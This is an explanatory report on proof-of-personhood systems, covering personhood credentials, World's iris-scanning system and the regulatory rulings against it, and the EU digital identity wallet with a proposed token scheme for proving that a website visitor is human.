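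In a web of trust, the issuer relies on existing members to vouch for newcomers. Vouching can be good evidence that someone exists, but it is weak evidence that she has enrolled only once, because she can ask separate groups of friends to vouch for her. Douceur found the same weakness in vouching between computers. Adler and colleagues suggest adding another check, such as biometrics, but concede that this may defeat the purpose of using a web of trust.

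The authors disagreed about which method is best and endorsed none. Two of the three lead authors were at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World. The paper discloses this connection and says it does not endorse World's system.

### Why they want several issuers

Adler and colleagues favor several issuers, each limiting how many credentials a person can get from it, so that people have a choice but can't collect credentials without end. If issuers gave out unlimited credentials, none would have much power over anyone or need to collect data to detect repeat applicants, but the credentials would do little against mass deception. A single issuer that gave each person one credential would do the most against deception, but anyone who distrusted that issuer or objected to its method would have to accept it anyway or go without a credential. South adds that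 having to enroll in person could be dangerous in some political environments.

The drawback is that the limits add up across all the issuers a site accepts. Adler and colleagues consider it far less harmful for one person to have three accounts than 100, which is reasonable for spam or fake reviews. Extra accounts matter much more in a vote, because people who could satisfy more issuers would get more ballots. Someone with a passport, a scanned iris and well-connected friends might vote three times, while someone with none of these might be unable to vote.

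Adler and colleagues offer some partial remedies but acknowledge that there is no perfect solution. A site could accept issuers that serve different populations, such as the residents of two different states. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could privately check whether an applicant had already used it with another issuer. But some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another, and a shared check would take that choice away. Accepting only one issuer would restore one vote per person, but it would give that issuer the power that Adler and colleagues wanted to spread across several.

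### Turning an identity into one key

Adler and colleagues describe what a system should do and only sketch how to build it. *SyRA* (ACM CCS 2025) gives a method for turning an existing identity into one secret key, from which the holder can derive one pseudonym per site.

SyRA derives Mara's secret from her nine-digit ID number using a verifiable random function, which nobody can compute without a secret key but whose results anyone can check. The same number always gives the same secret, so she can't get a second one. An ordinary hash would also ensure this, but anyone could hash all billion possible numbers, compute the pseudonyms that each would produce, and look for matches in a site's logs. SyRA's key is split among several issuers, so that only a large enough group of them can create Mara's secret. Her software then applies another verifiable random function to that secret and a site's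 name to produce her pseudonym there, without contacting the issuers again.

Mara would get the same secret if she applied again, so the issuers don't need a list of past applicants and have one less record to protect. She can also recover her secret this way after losing her phone. But if a thief had copied the secret, she couldn't replace it by applying again with the same ID number.

If enough dishonest issuers colluded, they could recompute Mara's secret from her ID number and search for her pseudonyms. SyRA's pseudonyms are therefore unlinkable only if too few issuers collude to do this, whereas Adler and colleagues ask for unlinkability even when issuers and services collude. Porcelli makes the more practical objection that SyRA relies on an existing identity credential but doesn't specify where a website would get one.

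The researchers have nevertheless implemented the design and measured its performance. Lib.rs' *syra* (2024) provides separate open-source code, including code for splitting the issuers' key. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) also splits a key among several parties, to build a blockchain registry that allows each person one account.

### What a security proof can establish

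In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) seek to give the idea a rigorous foundation. Their framework is meant to prove more than Adler and colleagues' proposal does, namely that someone is a real, unique and reputable human, optionally with attributes such as age or institutional affiliation. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which attests to uniqueness and basic attributes. Other people issue verifiable relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world interactions.

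LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a 2025 demonstration that uses personhood credentials and relationship credentials together. Alice and Bob, who both write open-source software, meet at an event and sign relationship credentials for each other. Alice later asks another software project for contributor access. She presents her personhood credential as evidence that she is a real person, and the credential Bob signed as evidence that someone who has met her confirms her work.

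Choudhuri and colleagues define security through ideal functionalities, as the SyRA paper also does. An ideal functionality is an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does exactly what the system should do. For example, it might give each person one pseudonym per site and never reveal whose it is. A protocol realizes the ideal if attackers can achieve no more against the protocol than they could against the imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues specify ideals that include Sybil-resistance, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability across contexts, then realize them with efficient constructions that combine the two credential types with zero-knowledge proofs.

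Such a result covers only what happens after the authority issues credentials. If a careless office gives Mara two personhood credentials, she can vote twice even if the cryptography works perfectly. Parity makes the same distinction in describing its system for the Polkadot blockchain. The cryptography proves only that someone belongs to a set of recognized members, and a separate process has to ensure that each member is a different person.

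### The risks its authors see

Adler and colleagues give what they call a preliminary outline of four areas of risk. The first is that people who lack documents or struggle with technology could lose access to services. They recommend offering several ways to enroll, providing fallback procedures, and keeping credentials optional for basic services. They add that the credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

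They also worry about free expression. People may speak less freely if they don't believe the credential is anonymous, and readers may dismiss posts from anyone who lacks one. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Several issuers would help those critics only if at least one is outside the government's control.

Concentrated power is a danger even in democracies, because issuers may decide which services can use their credentials, and large services decide which issuers to accept. The paper proposes audits, open-source code, minimal data collection and democratic oversight as safeguards.

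The last area is attacks on the system. Users could steal or buy credentials, and a dishonest site could trick visitors into uploading their IDs by pretending they need to re-authenticate. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues again propose audits, but unlinkability makes this fraud harder to catch because nobody can trace a suspicious account back to an enrollment record. An auditor would have to find it in the enrollment process itself.

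### What exists so far

Much of the work since 2024 has taken place at the Linux Foundation, where Choudhuri's co-author Hart Montgomery works. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* traces the effort to the XZ attack, in which a fictitious developer spent two years becoming a maintainer of a popular Linux utility and nearly caused a malware disaster. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already need two colleagues to sign their cryptographic keys. But the signing is manual, and it is useful only if everyone can see who signed whose key.

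A limit of one credential per person would not have stopped the XZ attack, since a state can easily supply one real person. Relationship credentials might have made the attack harder by requiring trusted developers to vouch for the newcomer, but a patient attacker could have earned their trust.

The Linux Foundation design lets any community, from a family or church to a nation state, issue membership credentials. These count as personhood credentials if the community gives each person only one. LF Decentralized Trust expects the model to scale to millions of communities. That is hard to reconcile with the case for limiting how many credentials each person can hold, because a person could join dozens of communities and collect a credential from each. The limit in practice would then depend on which communities a site accepted.

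By early 2026, developers had contributed reference code for eight types of credential and for the software that communities would run, but the specifications were unfinished. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *zkbk* is a library for issuing personhood credentials, vouching for other people and producing proofs. Its six initial contributors appear to have written the Choudhuri framework.

In a one-day trial in February 2026, 200 people at a conference used an app to exchange relationship credentials and formed more than 650 connections. The trial showed that the app worked for willing users who could meet face to face, but it did not test the app against people trying to cheat. ASML (2026), a Harvard lab that took part in events that week, reports that a workshop for kernel maintainers also examined the approach. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract for a talk scheduled for October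 7, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised a working demonstration and called the system ready for the kernel project to adopt, though adoption was still only a proposal at that point.

In November 2026, Porcelli described personhood credentials as "a concept and a framework without a deployment" and said the trusted issuer was "left unnamed". Some related systems do have users. Adler and colleagues say that British Columbia already issues a similar credential. They also cite user counts for three proof-of-personhood systems: 6 million sign-ups for World by July 2024 and, in 2022, roughly 17,000 members of Proof of Humanity and several thousand members of Idena. They did not evaluate whether any of the three meets both of their requirements.

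## World's iris-based proof of a unique human

World, the largest of those three systems, offers a credential to anyone who lets it scan their irises. It launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin, which is also the name of its cryptocurrency. The Worldcoin Foundation, based in the Cayman Islands, is legally responsible for the data. Tools for Humanity, the company Altman co-founded, built the scanner, called the Orb, which is about the size of a football.

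### Why the iris

World wants its credential to be open to everyone on Earth, wherever they were born and whatever papers they have, according to Dock's *Inside World ID*, a set of notes on a talk about the system. The credential can't depend on documents because 850 million people have no official ID, and many others live under governments whose documents outsiders have little reason to trust. Phone numbers reach more people, but one person can buy thousands of them. World DAO's *World ID*, part of the project's white paper, concludes that iris biometrics are the only way to verify uniqueness on a global scale.

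The argument rests on error rates. A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with one stored record, but enrollment compares a newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even rare errors add up. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a newcomer to a system of 20 million people would get about 20 false matches and could almost never enroll. With a billion people enrolled, the system would need an error rate of about one in a trillion to wrongly turn away only one newcomer in a thousand.

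World converts each scan into an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, gives its length as 12,800 digits. If every digit were an independent coin toss, two strangers' codes would differ in about 6,400 places and practically never in fewer than 6,000. Real digits are not independent, because neighboring parts of an iris resemble each other, so differences below 6,000 are more likely than they would be with coin tosses.

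Dock adds that people don't leave their irises on everything they touch, as they do fingerprints and DNA. Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, BayLDA (2025), sees the iris as the riskier choice. It argues that, with cameras everywhere, a sharp enough picture of a face could yield an iris code without the person noticing. World replies that ordinary pictures lack the resolution and infrared light that the Orb uses.

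### One enrollment

BayLDA investigated World for 20 months, and its decision describes the system as it stood in May 2024. An enrollment by Mara would have gone like this:

1. Mara installs World App, which generates a private key and a public key. The private key stays on her phone. She confirms that she is at least 18 and consents to the scan.
2. She holds a QR code up to the Orb, which checks that she is a live person and isn't wearing a contact lens with a fake iris pattern.
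3. The Orb photographs her eyes, computes her iris code, signs it and sends it to World's servers. The servers also receive her public key.
4. The servers count the digits in which her code differs from each stored code. Two scans of one eye are rarely identical, so a small enough difference counts as a match.
5. If there is no match, World keeps her code for future comparisons and adds her public key to a list on a blockchain. She can then claim a payment in Worldcoin. If there is a match, World refuses to enroll her.

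World needs a database for step 4 because Mara's iris code varies a little with each scan, unlike the ID number that SyRA uses. World has to keep something to compare the next scan with.

It kept the codes in plain text until May 2024, when it began splitting each code into two shares. Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary held one share, and the foundation's own subsidiary, Worldcoin Europe, held the other. Each share is a list of numbers that looks random and reveals nothing without the other. The method is called secure multi-party computation, and a simplified example shows how two companies can compare a new code with an old one that neither can see.

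Suppose the old code is 1011, and all results are remainders after division by 11. One company holds the random numbers 7, 4, 9 and 2. The other holds 5, 7, 3 and 10, so that the two numbers in each position add up to the old code's digit. Someone then arrives with the code 1001. Each company subtracts its number where the new code has a 1 and adds it where the new code has a 0. The first company gets 4 and the second gets 6. They add these to 2, the number of 1s in the new code, and get 12, which leaves 1, the number of places where the two codes differ.

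In this first version, both companies still saw each newcomer's code in plain text while they compared it, and both used Amazon's cloud. World later changed this. In a statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, it says that three outside entities now do the comparison and that neither World nor Tools for Humanity is one of them. According to World's privacy page, the system splits a new code immediately, so no party should see it whole. The comparison takes more work than in the toy version because the parties have to multiply numbers that none of them can see.

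Tools for Humanity says that the Orb holds the scan only in temporary memory, deletes it after the check, and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's phone. According to World DAO, that copy includes the images and the iris code. After enrollment, then, three things remain: the encrypted copy on Mara's phone, her public key on the blockchain, and the shares of her iris code.

### One login

Some weeks later, a forum asks Mara for proof that she is a unique person. Her app proves in zero knowledge that it knows the private key for one of the public keys on the blockchain, without revealing which one. World builds on Semaphore, an open-source library that arranges the public keys in a tree, where each node is a hash of the two below it. The proof only has to follow one path from Mara's key to the top, which takes 24 steps if there are 16 million keys. The app also gives the forum a pseudonym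 specific to that site.

According to World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, the proof hides Mara among everyone on the list, and nobody can tell that proofs for two applications came from the same person unless her private key leaks. World's servers received her iris code and public key together when she enrolled. Even if they kept a record of the pair, it wouldn't help them trace her logins, because a login reveals neither. Worldcoin's developer documentation, *Privacy*, says that users can't be linked even across separate anonymous actions. As documented, this is the strongest kind of unlinkability, which holds even if several relying parties work together with the issuer.

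But BayLDA found that World always receives a user's IP address when they use World ID, which could help it work out who is logging in. World DAO calls the Orb "the only trusted component in the system". That describes what a relying party has to trust, because anyone who extracted an Orb's signing key might be able to enroll people who don't exist. Mara also has to trust the holders of her iris code's shares never to combine them, which would reveal the code.

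### Users and partners

World App had passed 20 million users by December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. That count includes people without a verified World ID, since the app is also a cryptocurrency wallet that works without a scan. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The same day, World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and VanEck, along with an upgraded protocol that it was making open source.

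World moved into finance in October. Its banking product combines checks for a live person with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting World's technology and that the firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll employees.

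On Zoom, a blue badge marks a participant as human and as the person they claim to be. To get it, the participant uses their phone camera to check their face against the record made by the Orb. Confirming who someone is differs from confirming that they are a unique human. The check can show that the face belongs to the person who enrolled, but World ID contains no name, so the name has to come from somewhere else, such as an employer's account system.

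### Bavaria's order

BayLDA issued its order in December 2024, after coordinating it with the other European authorities concerned. The order covers the database but not the login.

World's consent form had split the processing into two parts. Mara consented to the first, the Orb computing her code and comparing it with the stored ones. For the second, keeping her code and comparing later applicants with it, World relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that doesn't require consent. BayLDA held that the second part uses biometric data to identify people uniquely, which the GDPR forbids unless an exception applies. The only exception that could have applied was explicit consent, which World had never requested for this part. BayLDA also found that the users' rights outweighed World's legitimate interest.

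It reprimanded the foundation for storing codes in plain text from July 2023 to May 2024, and ordered it to:

- erase the codes and shares collected up to 13 December 2024
- obtain explicit consent for storage and later comparisons
- give users a way to have their data erased
- stop storing and comparing codes and shares until it has done the last two

Breaking any of these orders would cost €50,000, and BayLDA reserved the right to impose a fine as well. But the deadlines don't start running until the decision is final. World appealed to a court in Ansbach the same month and may operate during the appeal, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*.

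World first argued that it doesn't know who its users are and only sorts people into new and existing users. BayLDA answered that identifying someone means picking out one person among many, with or without a name. It gave the example of a camera operator who follows someone across a crowded square and has therefore identified them, even without learning their name.

World also argued that the split codes are anonymous, which would put them outside the GDPR. BayLDA rejected this, partly because both companies in the two-party system had to follow the foundation's instructions. Contracts forbade combining the shares, but the foundation could change its instructions and have them combined. Amazon, a hacker or a government might also get hold of both shares. BayLDA did not decide whether the codes would be anonymous if an independent party held some of the shares on its own authority.

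The three-party design seems meant to meet that objection. World says the findings mainly concern technology it replaced in 2024, according to BlockTempo's *Germany orders Worldcoin to delete illegal iris data*. But BayLDA also argued that World uses the shares to recognize returning people without needing to combine them, an argument that applies to any number of parties. On that view, any version that can detect duplicates processes personal data.

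The appeal is about whether World's technology counts as anonymization under EU law, according to ID Tech. Gibson Dunn's *Europe Data Protection September 2026* (2026) reports that the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on anonymization in summer 2026. Whoever wins the appeal, splitting the iris codes means that a thief who steals one share learns nothing. BayLDA accepts that splitting may improve security, which matters for data that people can't change. It looked about 80 years ahead when it assessed the risk of misuse.

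### Other countries

Spain acted earlier, in March 2024, when its data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and using iris data for three months. Spain and Portugal suspended World's operations after complaints that it was scanning minors, according to DL News. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court* quotes World's data protection officer accusing the AEPD of bypassing the GDPR's procedures and spreading inaccurate claims. Spain's National Court refused to suspend the ban, and IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024) reported that the court supported the agency's decision.

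Before the order expired, World made a legally binding commitment to stay out of Spain until there was a final decision in Bavaria (AEPD, *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*, 2024). Escudé Macià (2024) reports in *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* that the Bavarian erasure order also covers the data from Spain. World has since resumed work in Portugal, while DL News reports that it has paused in Germany to overhaul its scanning stations.

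South Korea fined World about 1.1 billion won for collecting and transferring the iris data of about 30,000 people, according to BlockTempo. In Kenya, two advocacy groups, Katiba Institute and the Kenyan chapter of the International Commission of Jurists, won a High Court case against World in May 2025. The court ordered World to delete Kenyans' data and stop collecting it, as reported in CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection*. The court ruled against World partly because it had not completed the required data protection impact assessment before it began, according to Kirui (2025), in *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data in Kenya Over Privacy Breach*.

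In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator also ordered World to stop collecting biometric data, citing undue influence, lack of transparency and excessive collection. World called this a sudden change of interpretation that unsettles investors and said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data*.

### Consent in exchange for payment

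Kenya and the Philippines both objected to World paying people to sign up. The Kenyan court barred World from obtaining consent by offering digital tokens. A Philippine official said that consent compromised by payment "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice". World's recruitment methods may have added to the pressure to consent. In a court record published by Kenya Law, a marketing agency describes its job as finding agents to sign people up in malls and other public places.

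BayLDA was more cautious and left it to separate proceedings to decide whether consent to the scan itself was informed and freely given. But it said that paying people, keeping their codes without consent and giving them no way to withdraw after the scan created the impression that World wanted to buy the codes. Users could withdraw their consent only between ticking the consent box and completing the scan, which might be a few minutes or a few days.

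Consent can still be valid when people are paid for it, since they can weigh an offer and turn it down. Payment is harder to defend when the person needs the money and can't take the data back later. A sum that barely interests someone in Munich could matter a lot to someone poor in Nairobi, though both give up the same data. If World let people leave at any time and keep what they had received, the payment would bind them much less. The October 2026 partnerships also raise the question of consent, because an employee whose firm has an Orb in the office may find it hard to refuse even if nobody pays her.

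Paying people also adds to the need for a database. BayLDA found that World itself wanted to stop duplicates mainly to avoid paying the same person twice. Without payments, that reason would largely disappear, though websites would still want to keep out people with several credentials.

### Erasing someone the system must recognize

World told BayLDA that basing storage on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. Suppose the forum bans Mara permanently. If storage depended on her consent, she could ask World to erase her iris code, return to an Orb, and enroll as a new person with a new private key. She could then rejoin the forum under a pseudonym it has no record of.

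World offered an erasure option from 2 April to 8 May 2024. It ended the option when it introduced the shares, arguing that they weren't personal data and that it had no duty to erase them. BayLDA had warned that World could withdraw a voluntary option at any time. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, said in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) that the order would give all users an unrestricted opportunity to enforce their right to erasure.

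BayLDA doesn't think erasing the iris codes of people who leave would ruin the system. A person who leaves has no World ID, and one who comes back gets a new one, so nobody has two at once. For bans, it proposes that before erasing a code, World ask the connected services whether they have blocked that person. World could then keep the codes of banned people and erase everyone else's, instead of treating every user as a suspect.

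The proposal is hard to carry out because World, by design, doesn't know Mara's pseudonyms. If she had to reveal all of them so that World could ask about each, her request for erasure would link her accounts across all sites. Her phone could instead prove in zero knowledge that none of her pseudonyms is on a ban list, but every site would have to publish its list in a suitable form. World would also have to remove her old public key from the blockchain list, or she would have two working credentials after enrolling again.

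Checking for bans also wouldn't stop Mara from voting twice in a poll. She could vote, have her code erased, enroll again and vote again, all without any site having banned her. World could prevent this with a waiting period, keeping her shares until the poll closed and then erasing them. BayLDA says that temporary storage would be enough to protect World's payments, as long as people couldn't enroll again immediately.

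The conflict is therefore narrower than World claims, but it remains. World needs to keep a record of Mara only until the epoch ends to enforce a daily limit or run a poll, but for as long as the ban lasts to enforce a permanent ban. BayLDA accepts that keeping a banned person's code against her will could then be necessary.

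## The EU identity wallet as the source of proof

World keeps iris codes because it has no other way to recognize someone who tries to enroll twice. A state can usually do this with its existing records of births, naturalizations and residents, which it also uses to issue identity documents. If a website could get proof that a visitor appears in those records, without learning which entry is theirs, nobody would need to build a new biometric database or pay people to join it.

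The European Union is building a digital wallet that could supply this proof. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a European Digital Identity Wallet (the EU wallet), an app that holds official credentials and shows them to websites.

### The case for starting from the state

The security argument is older than the wallet. According to Porcelli, the researchers behind SybilGuard, which uses social networks to defend against Sybil attacks, thought in 2008 that an authority could easily control such attacks by issuing one credential per government-issued number. But they doubted that everyone in the world would trust one authority, and expected the demand for sensitive information to scare users away. Porcelli replies that European governments already hold this information and that websites never need to see it. This answers the worry about sensitive information better than the one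 about trust, because a wallet for EU residents doesn't help someone in Brazil.

States also check people more thoroughly than websites do. EU law has three levels of assurance for electronic identity (low, substantial and high), and a wallet has to meet the highest.

The other argument is that a legislature can impose privacy duties. World could withdraw its erasure option once it decided it had no duty to offer one, but a wallet provider can't drop a duty that the law imposes. This will reassure people less if they fear the government itself, since it keeps the register and has a say in changing the law.

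### What the regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires each member state to provide at least one wallet. The state can build it, commission it, or recognize one that somebody else provides. The wallet must be free for individuals, and the app's code must be open source. Using it is voluntary. Article 5a(15) forbids disadvantaging people without a wallet when they look for work or use public and private services, and they must still be able to identify themselves in other ways.

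The core of each wallet is the person identification data, or PID, a credential that the state or a body acting for it signs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) lists five mandatory attributes: family name, given name, date of birth, place of birth and nationality. The provider must cryptographically bind the PID to one wallet, and the state must ensure that the PID is "unique for the Member State".

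That phrase is a weaker guarantee than it seems. Two women named Anna Nováková could be born in Prague on the same day and have the same five attributes. According to a recital, states should then add optional attributes, such as the home address, until each set of data fits only one person. This rule prevents two people from having the same PID, but it doesn't clearly prevent one person from having a PID on each of two phones, or a dual citizen from getting one from each country. The underlying register may list each person once, but that doesn't mean each person has only one credential.

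The regulation also requires the wallet to let the holder disclose some attributes and withhold others. The wallet must generate pseudonyms and store them encrypted on her device, and a relying party may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user. If Mara's bank and her forum both used the wallet, only the bank could insist on her name.

Each wallet keeps a log of the relying parties it has dealt with and the data each one received, so that the holder can ask for data to be erased or report a suspicious request. The wallet's provider may not collect more information about its use than the service needs. The log is a useful safeguard for someone who shows her ID a few times a year, but if she used the wallet to prove she is human to every site she read, it would become a browsing history stored on her phone.

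Article 5a(16) contains the main rule against tracking, in two parts:

- Once a credential has been issued, the wallet's technical framework must not let its issuer "or any other party" obtain data for tracking, linking or correlating what the user does, unless she explicitly allows it.
- The framework must "enable" techniques that ensure unlinkability when a credential doesn't need to identify its user. (The official English text misprints the word as "unlikeability".)

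Since the ban covers any party, it appears to require the strongest kind of unlinkability, which holds even if relying parties collude with the issuer. But the ban refers to attestations of attributes, such as diplomas and licenses, and the regulation treats these separately from the PID. Someone could therefore argue that it doesn't fully protect a PID used as proof of personhood. The Commission's PID rules repeat only the weaker duty to enable unlinkability. A recital adds that states should integrate zero-knowledge proofs into the wallet, but recitals aren't binding, and the signature formats the wallets use remain linkable.

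### Why a website can't just ask

Under Article 5b, anyone who intends to rely on the wallet for a digital service must register in the member state where they are established. They must give their name, contact details and intended use, including the data they will request. They may not ask users for any other data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out the procedure and applies from 24 December 2026. Each state publishes its register online. Only registered parties can get an access certificate, which they use to identify themselves to the wallet.

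Registration is meant to protect people from fraudulent or excessive requests. A fake shop without a certificate can't query Mara's wallet. If her forum registers to ask for proof of age and then asks for home addresses, the registrar can suspend or cancel its registration, and the forum loses its certificate.

Anyone who relies on the wallet must register, which suits a bank much better than a site that needs no data and only checks whether its visitors are human. Registration is supposed to be cheap and, where possible, automated, and it requires no prior authorization. Even so, a pseudonymous blogger would have to put a name and contact details in a public register just to check that her readers are people. The rules also provide only for parties established in a member state, which leaves out sites run from elsewhere.

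Details of the rules are still changing. In July 2026 the Commission updated the technical standards for registration and the PID, according to *eIDAS*, a set of summaries by the wallet vendor iGrant.io.

### Turning a PID into a bare proof

In a March 2025 discussion paper, which Porcelli cites, the Commission wrote that proving possession of a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as a rate limit prevented people from re-using the proof. The paper is not binding, and the Commission wrote it for discussion with the member states.

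A relying party can already request a PID without requesting any of its attributes. The wallet then returns the signed credential and a proof that the device holds the matching key. But sites can use the signed credential to link visits, as with Mara's driver's license. Every site that asked for it would also have to register.

Porcelli's Clear Human Web is the most complete design for avoiding both problems. It is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has deployed it. A single organization, the token issuer, would register as a relying party, check PIDs, and give each person a stock of blind-signed Privacy Pass tokens. Websites would accept these tokens without contacting a wallet. The PID and the token protocol would not change.

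Besides the token issuer, the design needs three things. The reader's browser stores and spends tokens, at first with the help of an extension. Each site puts a gate, software that requires a token, in front of its pages. A public issuer list names the token issuers that a site accepts and gives each one's current key.

### A refill and three sites

Porcelli illustrates the design with Alice, who has a PID and reads three sites, A, B and C. He leaves the epoch length and the number of tokens to each token issuer, so suppose that an epoch lasts a month and Alice gets 200 tokens.

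1. At the start of the month, her browser asks the token issuer for a refill.
2. The token issuer asks her wallet for a natural person's PID without any attributes, and for the pseudonym that the wallet uses with this token issuer. It has to specify a natural person because companies can have wallets too.
3. Alice approves the request. Her wallet sends the signed PID, a proof that her phone holds the matching key, and the pseudonym.
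4. The token issuer checks that the signature is valid and that the PID has neither expired nor been revoked. It records only the pseudonym and the number of refills it has served.
5. Her browser sends 200 blinded random numbers. The token issuer signs them, and the browser removes the blinding and stores the finished tokens.

That evening Alice opens site A. The gate requests a token, checks the one her browser sends, and sets a session cookie. Alice can then read more pages on A without using another token, subject to the site's rate limit.

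She uses one token at site B and one at site C, which leaves 197. If she returns to A the next day, after the cookie has expired, she uses another, and nothing in the new token shows that she has been there before. At the end of the month the token issuer changes its key, and any tokens she has left stop working.

She doesn't use the wallet during these visits. Its log for the month lists one refill and none of the sites, so the design also avoids creating a browsing history on her phone.

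Publishers go through a similar check. The person who runs site A asks a token issuer to blind-sign the site's domain name, which means signing it without seeing it. The gate then shows the result to visitors as a badge. The badge proves that someone with a PID has vouched for the domain in this epoch, so the pseudonymous blogger could show that a person stands behind her site without entering her name in a register. It doesn't prove that the pages are honest or that she wrote them, since someone could vouch for a site written entirely by a language model.

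Search engines and archives have no PID, so they identify themselves with a signature instead. Each site decides which of them to admit.

### What each party learns

The token issuer learns that someone with a valid PID obtained tokens, and when. It doesn't learn Alice's name, because her wallet disclosed no attributes, and it can't recognize her tokens when she spends them, because it signed them blind. It does see the signed PID, and can recognize it at her next refill unless the wallet uses a new copy each time. Even with a new copy, the issuer can link her refills through her pseudonym.

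Site A learns that a person vouched for this visit, and which token issuer checked her. If each country has its own token issuer, this also reveals her country. When A, B and C compare their records, they find three unrelated random numbers. Alice's network address could still link the visits, as it can on any three sites today. Porcelli proposes eventually hiding the address with Tor, a network that relays traffic to conceal where it comes from.

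A site working with the token issuer can learn slightly more, namely that the visitor is one of the people who refilled in that epoch. In the first month of a service with 50 users, that leaves 50 candidates. Alice's browser refills well in advance to make it harder to narrow these down by comparing timestamps.

The state issued Alice's PID but does not see her visits to websites. Whether it can see her requests for more tokens depends on how the token issuer checks for revoked PIDs. If the issuer downloads the complete revocation list, the state learns only that somebody fetched the list, but a query about her PID alone would reveal that she was asking for tokens.

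The state learns more if it runs the token issuer or obtains its records. It can then match the signed PID with its own files and learn that Alice has tokens and how often she gets more. It still can't see what she reads, but where few people use the system, even a list of its users could be sensitive. The state can also revoke her PID, which would stop her from getting more tokens, though those she already has would work until the epoch ends.

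The tokens therefore protect Alice better than showing her PID directly to each site would, and they don't require wallets to adopt new cryptography.

### What the tokens can't do

The Clear Human Web shows that a person has vouched for a client. It currently cannot be used to count people, because Alice could use all 200 tokens in one poll. Current wallet specifications also let her delete her pseudonym at the token issuer and create another to get 200 more tokens.

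It also does not keep out scrapers that have a person behind them, because Porcelli deliberately allows people to hand tokens to their programs. If site A permits ten pages a minute in sessions of an hour, each token allows 600 pages, and a program with all of Alice's tokens could copy 120,000 pages in a month. The site could lower its limit, but that would slow down human readers too. A publisher would therefore exclude crawlers that nobody vouches for and cap the rest, which is useful but far from limiting the web to human readers.

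A single token issuer that signed tokens without checking PIDs would also let unlimited numbers of machines into every site that accepted its tokens, until someone removed its key from the issuer list. Porcelli doesn't settle who should maintain the list, or whether there should be one for the whole EU, one for each country or one for each site.

Porcelli reads the law as not requiring the sites to register, but a regulator might disagree. The Commission's rules define a wallet-relying party as one that "intends to rely upon wallet units", and he argues that a gate relies only on tokens. The EU's age-verification app provides a precedent, since its specification exempts sites that check its proofs of age from registering. But Article 5b(10) of the regulation treats intermediaries acting on behalf of relying parties as relying parties themselves, which suggests that a site could count as one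 even if somebody else queries the wallet for it. If regulators saw token issuers as such intermediaries, the design would lose one of its two main advantages.

Porcelli would like to do without the token issuer in the end. Alice's browser would hold a reusable zero-knowledge proof that she has a PID, and would derive her per-site pseudonyms from that PID. He sets out three steps toward this:

1. Wallets limit each person to one pseudonym at the token issuer, so that nobody can collect a second stock of tokens.
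2. Wallets prove possession of a PID in zero knowledge, so that not even the token issuer sees the signed credential.
3. The proof itself produces the per-site pseudonym, the token issuer disappears, and the browser connects through Tor.

The second step alone would remove the limit gained in the first, because a proof that reveals only that some valid PID exists gives nobody anything to count. The third step would restore the limit. Today's wallets support none of the three steps. In the final version, sites would accept a proof made directly from the wallet's own credential, so it is less clear that they could avoid registering, though Porcelli expects them to remain unregistered.

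### Where the rollout stands

Most of the wallets don't exist yet. Member states have until 24 December 2026, 24 months after the implementing acts took effect, to provide them. The registration rules begin to apply the same day. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one.

Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Latvia now expects to launch in the first half of 2027 and is still working on its regulations and procurement. Germany plans to launch in January 2027.

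Ozols and Euronews may be counting different things. The regulation requires accredited bodies to certify each wallet, and Daily Baltic reports that the Commission is still developing the certification requirements. A country could therefore have released an app that doesn't yet meet all the legal conditions.

Websites and companies will take longer still to accept the wallet. Private firms that must use strong authentication to identify customers online, including banks and telecom companies, have until December 2027, and small firms are exempt. The largest online platforms must accept it if they require users to log in, but only when a user asks to use it. A token issuer would have to register under rules that don't apply until 24 December, and would then need enough wallet holders to hide Alice among them. In most member states, the issuer therefore couldn't start before 2027.

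## Limiting each visitor's rate instead of proving personhood

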